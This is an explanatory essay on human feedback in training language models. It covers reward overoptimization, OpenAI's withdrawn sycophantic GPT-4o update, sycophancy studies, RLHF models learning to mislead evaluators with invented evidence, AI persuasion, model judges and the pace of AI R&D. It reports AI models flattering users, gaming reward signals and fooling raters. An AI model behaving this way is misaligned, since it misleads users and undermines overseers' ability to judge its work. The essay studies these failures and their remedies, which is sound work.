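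Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

More human data helps, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that continues, a developer who has gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need about 1.2 billion to gain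 the same amount again. Growth with log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and would require 150 million. Either way, buying more comparisons of the same kind soon stops being a sensible way to improve the model.

Under their theory, the permitted divergence should grow with log M, so doubling the data justifies only a little more optimisation. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, which is encouraging given how often raters disagree. However, the noise was independent across labels, and a model made all the judgements. People who share a weakness for flattery would make correlated errors, which don't average out.

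### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

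OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

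Giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can shift the total reward from favoring a frank answer to favoring a flattering one. Suppose the main reward scores the flattering answer one point below the frank one, while user ratings score it two points above. If user ratings have a weight of 20% and the main reward 80%, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. If user ratings have a weight of 40% and the main reward 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

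The tests before release gave mixed signals:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style.
- No test for sycophancy formed part of the release process.

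OpenAI relied on the metrics and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked an answer when they read it. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, that flattery would have improved its trial results. The version of Llama 4 tuned for Arena's voters scored well there for a similar reason.

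The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

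OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

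"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy by analysing 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

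The team then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time, though a bare correction explains nothing and so isn't much help. The sycophantic answer usually lost to corrections that explained the error, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive.

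Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning on this reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds the team measured.

The most recent measurements separate agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model judge to rate how far answers agreed with the user and whether the user was right. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

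| Preference data | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where the user was right, so it is hard to argue that human feedback generally teaches flattery. The Arena result in the last column is still a warning for anyone who trains on those votes, because voters clearly leaned towards answers that took the user's side when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

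Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at two other sources of sycophancy. They trained a small model with an automated judge whose rubric emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. Its rate of inappropriate agreement ended 2.95 points higher than with rubrics that played those values down. They had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The second source had a larger effect and involved no training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A developer who tests a model only on prompts without a user profile would miss this effect.

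### More convincing without being more correct

Flattery is at least visible to a careful reader. A worse outcome would be a model that learns to make wrong answers look right. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing evaluators' judgements of a model's answers before and after RLHF. Correctness barely changed, but the evaluators approved more answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
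|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions on a passage, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

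The experiment had serious faults, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so the language model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models never received the passage, so their scores could not reflect whether an answer was correct. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original set-up themselves, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

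They repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of the original problem. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since about a third of its problems were cut short.

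Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence about training when the scorer cannot check the answer, which can happen without any bug if raters lack the time or expertise. The human results still need explaining, because the evaluators had the whole passage and three minutes to use it, yet the model's wrong answers fooled them far more often after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation.

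### AI persuaders and human raters

Current models can be very persuasive when asked to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI's effect on donations to Save the Children was more than three times that of the fundraisers.

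The advantage seems to come from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

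Participants hardly noticed falsehoods, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on raters. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A rater who judges accuracy by impression is probably not measuring it at all, and may reward an answer for containing many claims.

But the study tested people talking to a system instructed to persuade them, not raters. The conversations were mostly about questions with no right answer, and nobody had asked the participants to look for errors. A rater usually compares two answers, and one may reveal a mistake in the other. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters little for training, because raters give their opinions immediately.

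### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy is to give whoever scores the answers a way to check them. Chandna and colleagues' comparison of full and shortened passages is one measure of its effect. Wen and colleagues provide another. When they rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

A model could help human raters by criticising the answer, writing test cases or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had seldom tested such help on actively misleading errors, where raters need it most. Limiting answer length is another obvious idea given Hackenburg and colleagues' results, but they measured its effect on persuasion, not on raters' accuracy.

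Better instructions have some measured effect when the scorer is a model. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the Claude 2 reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. Without the exchange, using the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers left about 75% of the hardest misconceptions uncorrected, whereas a perfect judge of truthfulness would have left about 25%. The evidence for human raters is indirect. The Community Alignment annotators showed almost no preference for agreement, but they differed from the other groups in many ways besides their instructions.

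A separate honesty reward is more direct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false claim, and cites earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a reliable detector, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge, which matched human verdicts about 92% of the time, may not be accurate enough. Suppose a model agrees with users in 1,000 answers, and the user is wrong in 100 of them. A detector that errs 8% of the time in either direction would catch 92 of those 100 but also penalise 72 answers that were right to agree. About 44% of the penalties would therefore train the model to contradict people who were correct.

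Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. If three of them score one answer 3.0, 2.8 and 0.4, and another 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. Ranking answers by their minimum score prevents a flaw in one or two of the models from putting the wrong answer first. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though in one of them they did not eliminate it. An ensemble does not protect against a weakness that all the raters share, since every reward model will learn it.

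After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. It has published no measurement of how well this works. Some testers had thought the updated model felt slightly off, and the policy would have given them a way to stop its launch.

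## How fast a model can be improved with people in the loop

Cycle time is the time from changing a model to knowing whether the change helped. A developer can test several changes at once, but a change that builds on an earlier result has to wait for that result. A developer can make about 50 such changes in a row each year if the cycle time is a week, but only one if the only evidence comes from an annual entrance exam.

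### The parts of a round

In each round, the developer trains the changed model, has it write answers to a set of prompts (sampling), collects judgements of the answers and analyses the results:

cycle time = training + sampling + judging + analysis

Training a new version of a model or generating its answers can be the slowest step. The Olmo team trained trial versions at four learning rates in parallel, which took 36 hours. A chat model writes an answer in seconds, but an agent may need much longer. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where people submit a dataset and a question, then compare two AI-written analyses without knowing which model produced which. The average analysis took 12 minutes to run.

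With enough hardware, a developer can run thousands of these jobs in parallel, and analysing the votes is mostly a short calculation. But people have to do the judging, and how long that takes depends first on how many votes the developer needs.

### How many votes a comparison needs

Suppose people compare a new version of a model with the old one, and the new version's true win rate is p. The developer wants to tell p from 50%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equal (95% confidence) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The number of votes needed is about

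n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Votes needed | Work at three minutes a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 10 hours |
| 55% | 780 | 39 hours |
| 52% | 4,900 | 245 hours |
| 51% | 19,600 | 980 hours |

Telling two models apart takes four times as many votes when the win rate is half as far from 50%, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Win rates between strong models are often close to 50%. In Arena's text ranking for November 2026, the first-place model would beat the fourth in only about 52% of comparisons.

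These figures assume that every vote is independent and careful. If 10% of raters click at random, the gap shrinks by a tenth and the developer needs about 6,000 votes instead of 4,900. The developer also learns less from ten people judging the same 490 pairs of answers than from single votes on 4,900 different pairs, because an unusual prompt among the 490 counts ten times.

### What more raters can and can't speed up

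Hiring more raters increases throughput, the number of judgements they complete in a day, but does not shorten the time each judgement takes. The table shows a round that needs 4,900 three-minute votes, assuming that training takes 36 hours, sampling one hour and analysis three hours, and that raters work seven hours a day. The figures are elapsed hours, including nights.

| | 10 raters | 50 raters | 500 raters |
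|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judging | 75.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Analysis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cycle time | 115.5 | 44.9 | 40.5 |

Increasing the number of raters from 10 to 50 shortens a round by almost three days, but going from 50 to 500 saves only about four more hours, because by then training takes up most of the round. For short answers, a developer with enough money can therefore keep human judgement from slowing down the choice between versions. Using human ratings to reward every answer during training is harder, because a single pass can produce hundreds of thousands of answers.

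METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Judging a piece of work usually takes less time than doing it. In GDPval, a grader's first judgement of a task took 27% as long as the task. At the same ratio, judging a 27-hour task would take more than seven hours, and 4,900 such comparisons would take one person about 18 years. A thousand raters could finish in about a week, but even with more raters, the first verdict would take nearly a full working day.

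The tasks behind the 27-hour figure have answers that can be checked, so nobody has to compare the results by eye. But METR still needs people to find out how long the tasks take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. If three people each attempt 20 tasks of 27 hours, they need 1,620 hours in total.

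This human timing is also the weakest part of the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the timing as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

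More raters also can't shorten a wait that has nothing to do with effort, such as the year between entrance exams.

### Weekly rounds

Published schedules for collecting human feedback are close to what this arithmetic suggests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes updating reward models and language models about once a week with fresh human judgements. Meta also collected judgements in weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023, gathering more than a million. The round with 10 raters in the table above takes nearly five days, so a weekly schedule leaves a little time to correct mistakes.

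DSArena is a more recent example, though it ranks models rather than training one. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months, or about 17 votes a day. That was enough to clearly separate its top two models, with Claude Opus 5 leading GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points (95% range 73 to 196). A model with that lead wins about 68% of comparisons, which a developer could detect with fewer than 60 votes directly comparing the two models.

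DSArena would be far too slow for choosing between similar versions of a model. Collecting 4,900 votes at 17 a day would take more than nine months, even if every vote compared the same pair. The site spread its votes over all 66 pairs of its 12 models, an average of 31 votes per pair.

### Why old judgements go stale

A developer cannot collect a large set of human judgements once and reuse it indefinitely, because the judgements are about answers from earlier models. If raters rejected many of those answers for obvious factual errors, a reward model trained on the judgements learns to penalise such errors. Once the language model rarely makes them, its answers differ in other ways, such as how well they handle an ambiguous request, and the old judgements include few examples of those differences.

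Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of familiar pairs of responses correctly and does no better than chance on a new kind of pair. If the new kind makes up 10% of the pairs the language model produces, overall accuracy is 72.5%. If it makes up 60%, accuracy falls to 60%. Training speeds up this shift because the language model learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. Meta's team therefore collected new preferences on the latest version of Llama 2 before each round of tuning.

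Human judgements can remain useful for a while after newer models appear. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 20,160 human choices between AI-built websites. It correctly predicted about 70% of later choices between websites from more advanced models. They did not train a second reward model on recent choices for comparison, so the result does not show how much accuracy was lost by using older ones.

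### Stopping early and choosing comparisons

The vote counts above assume the developer fixes the number of votes in advance. Checking the result after every vote and stopping at the first "significant" lead would produce far too many false alarms. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that allows early stopping without this problem.

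The method works like a series of bets. Models A and B each start with an account of 1. A vote for A multiplies A's account by, for example, 1.2 and B's by 0.8, and a vote for B does the opposite. If the models are equally good, the expected value of each account stays at 1, so the chance that A's account ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The same limit applies if A is worse. The developer can therefore stop collecting votes as soon as either account reaches 20 and declare that model better, with at most a 5% chance of picking the worse one.

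If A's true win rate is 60%, this takes about 150 votes on average. At 52%, the best bets are much smaller (1.04 and 0.96), and the average is about 3,700. Stopping early saves votes when the evidence is clear, but halving the gap between the win rate and 50% still roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose which prompts people see. A request to convert miles to kilometres may produce two equally good answers, while a harder request may produce answers that clearly differ in quality. A language model uses the prompts and earlier results to predict where people will have a clear preference. The researchers show people those prompts more often and weight each vote so that the overall result still applies to the ordinary mix of prompts.

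That adjustment removes much of the saving in votes. In one of the paper's examples, people prefer one model 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another. By the paper's formula, even perfect knowledge of those preferences would reduce the votes needed by only about 9%. With preferences of 60% and 50%, the reduction would be about 1%. Consistent with these small reductions, experiments on two collections of human votes found that choosing prompts this way needed fewer votes than choosing them at random in about 57% of trials.

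The larger savings come from ranking many models. Comparing every pair of 46 models would require 1,035 contests, but merge sort, a standard way to put a list in order, needs at most 213. The method also allows more errors where two models are hard to tell apart and their order matters little.

| Collection of human votes | Share of stored votes used | Agreement with people's choices | Agreement when using every vote |
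|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |

A random order would agree with 50% of choices. Sorting with a fixed error limit for each pair reduced the LMArena share to 15.0%, and the extra refinement reduced it further to 9.7%. The percentages also depend on how many votes each collection contained, because the team replayed stored votes instead of recruiting people.

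A site like Arena could probably save a lot of human effort this way. But a developer who wants to know whether today's version beats yesterday's has only one pair to compare, so sorting can't help. The developer would do better to reserve human votes for changes that seem likely to make a large difference.

### Written comments instead of one number

A vote or a pass-or-fail mark gives the model at most one bit of information about a whole answer. A comment such as "You assumed in line two that the knight was lying" shows the model where the error is. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to train on such comments.

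In both methods, the model answers a question, receives a comment and tries again. Users want a good first answer, so the training has to improve the answers the model gives without a comment. The first method trains the model to give its revised answer straight away. The second trains it to predict the comment, which teaches it to recognise faults in its own work.

Training on revisions requires a change to the usual reward calculation. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and that two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are. Subtracting the revisions' average from each revision's reward gives zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Song and colleagues subtract the average of the first attempts instead, which gives each revision +0.75.

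| Test | Before training | Reward only | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| 500 problems from MATH | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Comments helped a lot on the puzzles but only a little in mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different collections. Training on revisions worked less well when the team replaced each comment with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the comments mattered.

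But the comments were written by a model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion, so some of the gain may simply be knowledge passed on from the larger model. Human comments would also cost more than human votes. If a useful comment takes ten minutes and a vote takes three, the model has to learn more than three times as much from the comment to justify the extra time. The puzzle results make that plausible, but testing it would require an experiment with human commenters.

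### Model judges

The other way to shorten a round is to replace some or all of the people with a reward model or a model judge. A model judge needs no new training and compares two answers in seconds, and a developer can run thousands of these comparisons at once.

DSArena and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* both checked model judges against individual human votes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | What it compared | Agreement with human votes |
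|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Data analyses | 66.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Data analyses | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Data analyses | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reading the code | Websites | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, also seeing the site in use | Websites | 69.1% |

No judge could reach 100% agreement with human votes, because people disagree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time on a different task. Each comparison in these two collections has only one human vote, so we can't tell how close the judges come to agreeing with it as often as a second person would.

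A model judge that agrees with people 67% of the time can still detect improvement if its errors are random. If people prefer the new version 55% of the time, the judge would pick it 0.55 × 0.67 + 0.45 × 0.33 = 51.7% of the time. The developer would then need about 6,800 model judgements instead of 780 human votes, which is usually worthwhile because each judgement takes only a few seconds.

This trade is bad if the judge consistently favours a feature people don't care about. A bias that adds two points to the new version's win rate is larger than the 1.7-point signal in this example, and more judgements would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

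Sun and colleagues found consistent differences between judges and people. In 500 comparisons, people chose the analysis with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the three judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. People also favoured reports with more pages more than the judges did, while the judges were more inclined to choose analyses that had used more tools and produced more files. When Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models by each judge's votes, the rankings correlated with the one from human votes at only 0.46 to 0.64. Some of that mismatch must be chance, since 500 comparisons leave fewer than eight on average for each pair of models.

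When a judge disagrees with a user, the judge is not always wrong. In one analysis of survival times, the user chose the report with better charts. All three judges chose the other, and two of them cited its correct treatment of people whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other had better methods. They chose the report with better methods 68% to 78% of the time, while people chose it 41% of the time. However, the judges had decided which methods were better, so their percentages partly measure whether they agreed with their own opinions.

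### Letting the judge try the product

Some faults, such as a game character that walks through walls, are obvious when playing a game but not when reading its code. Chi and colleagues therefore had an agent use each website for up to 30 steps, clicking and typing, and gave the judge a record of what happened. They tested this on 6,858 pairs of websites that visitors to Arena had compared. Gemini 3 Flash improved by a modest 3.5 points (see the table above), and GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve significantly.

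The benefit of playing the game was clearer for specific faults. In a separate set of games, the team listed requirements such as being able to stand on a platform. Judges that only read the code recognised 63.0% of the unmet requirements, and judges that also played the game recognised 71.1%. Both recognised more than 90% of the requirements that were met.

Model judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Chi and colleagues had the judge compare every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the number of comparisons but removes most of the bias. Their main remaining obstacle was the price of running an agent that looks at the screen before each action, since every look needs a separate call to a model. For training, they used random clicks on buttons and text boxes instead.

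They trained a small model with a reward based on these clicks and compared it with one trained on a reward for the code alone. The click-trained model wrote 35.7% less code, and the share of its websites that failed to build fell from 18.7% to 11.5%. Reward models that take only code as input are known to favour long programs, and this one received no code. A model judge also preferred the click-trained model's websites to the original model's, with a 6.7-point gain in win rate. That comparison covered only the sites that worked and involved no people.

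### Written principles and self-rewarding models

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, people write principles instead of labelling answers. A language model criticises and revises answers according to these principles, and its judgements are then used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In an early comparison by Lee and colleagues, this kind of AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback.

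AI feedback can make the cycle much shorter when a developer changes what the model should do. A new rule about medical advice requires human raters to learn new instructions, practise applying them and make a new set of judgements. If the feedback comes from a model that follows written principles, the developer can edit a sentence and have the model relabel the old answers overnight. People still have to check whether the model applies the new sentence as intended.

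Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to score them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trained the next version on these preference pairs. They did this twice, producing three versions in all.

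| | First version | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The paper is well known for showing that the model got slightly better at judging as it got better at writing. But most of its improvement as a judge came from human input. Without the scoring examples, which the team had filtered using human rankings, the model agreed with human judgments 65.1% of the time. Those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training added another 3.

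GPT-4 may have rewarded the answers for their length, since model judges often favour long answers. In a small human check over 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the third version to a basic one 66% of the time and the basic one 18% of the time, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. Arithmetic did not improve, perhaps because a model that gets a sum wrong is likely to accept the same mistake when it marks the answer.

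The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more than any of this training. With a different five-point scale, the basic model's agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. A developer who relies on a model judge therefore still needs some human judgements to check whether the instructions work.

### Does human judgement limit AI that improves AI?

If AI systems can do AI research, waiting for people may become the slowest part of improving a model. Yang and colleagues describe an alternative in which people only start the system, and models then collect data, train and evaluate without continuous human supervision. Researchers disagree about how much human judgement limits the speed of improvement.

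People who expect human evaluation to slow progress only a little can point to work that programs can check. Unit tests, proof checkers and known answers give a reward immediately, and much of AI research has similar measures, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts new text. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI adds that progress on tasks without easy checks may not have sped up in the same way.

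Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share in February at under 1%. People supervised the work. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how reliably language models can judge such work, which is in question.

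An outside assessment reached a similar conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research is probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders have to rely on METR's.

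The case on the other side starts with simple arithmetic. If people still do a share s of the work at the old speed, and everything else becomes k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

With s at 20% and k at 10, research goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, it could go at most five times as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that in programming, work other than coding can cap the gain from faster coding. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions in Kwa's model.

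By the same formula, the 26% estimate cannot explain a doubling by itself. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went on as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would also require AI to speed up the work that people lead. This is plausible, since engineers use models for nearly everything they write.

Models do worse where no program can check the result. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The test-design result matters more here, because a system that improves itself needs good tests to measure whether it has improved.

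Adding more model judges may not help catch the errors that one judge misses. If two judges each miss 10% of errors independently, both will miss the same error 1% of the time. If they learned from similar text and tend to miss the same errors, that could rise to nearly 10%. The problem is worst when a model trains on its own judgements, since any error it can't recognise may earn a full reward.

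Human judges miss errors too. But checking work is often easier than doing it, as the GDPval times suggest, so people may remain useful judges of work they could not have produced themselves. Model judges that run the code or play the game can extend the range of work people can judge by finding faults for them to confirm.

Present evidence suggests that human judgement no longer limits how fast models improve at programming and mathematics, and it is unlikely to do so again. In other work, developers can also make the loop as fast as they like by using models as judges, but they then risk training the model to do whatever the judge rewards, with little idea whether it is getting better in the ways people care about.

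A developer could measure that risk by running several automated rounds and then asking people to compare the latest version with the first, without knowing which is which. If the latest version's true win rate is 55%, 780 votes would probably be enough to detect the improvement. That is only 39 hours of work at three minutes a vote. If the judge's scores have risen sharply but people see no difference, the extra rounds have mostly trained the model to score well with the judge.
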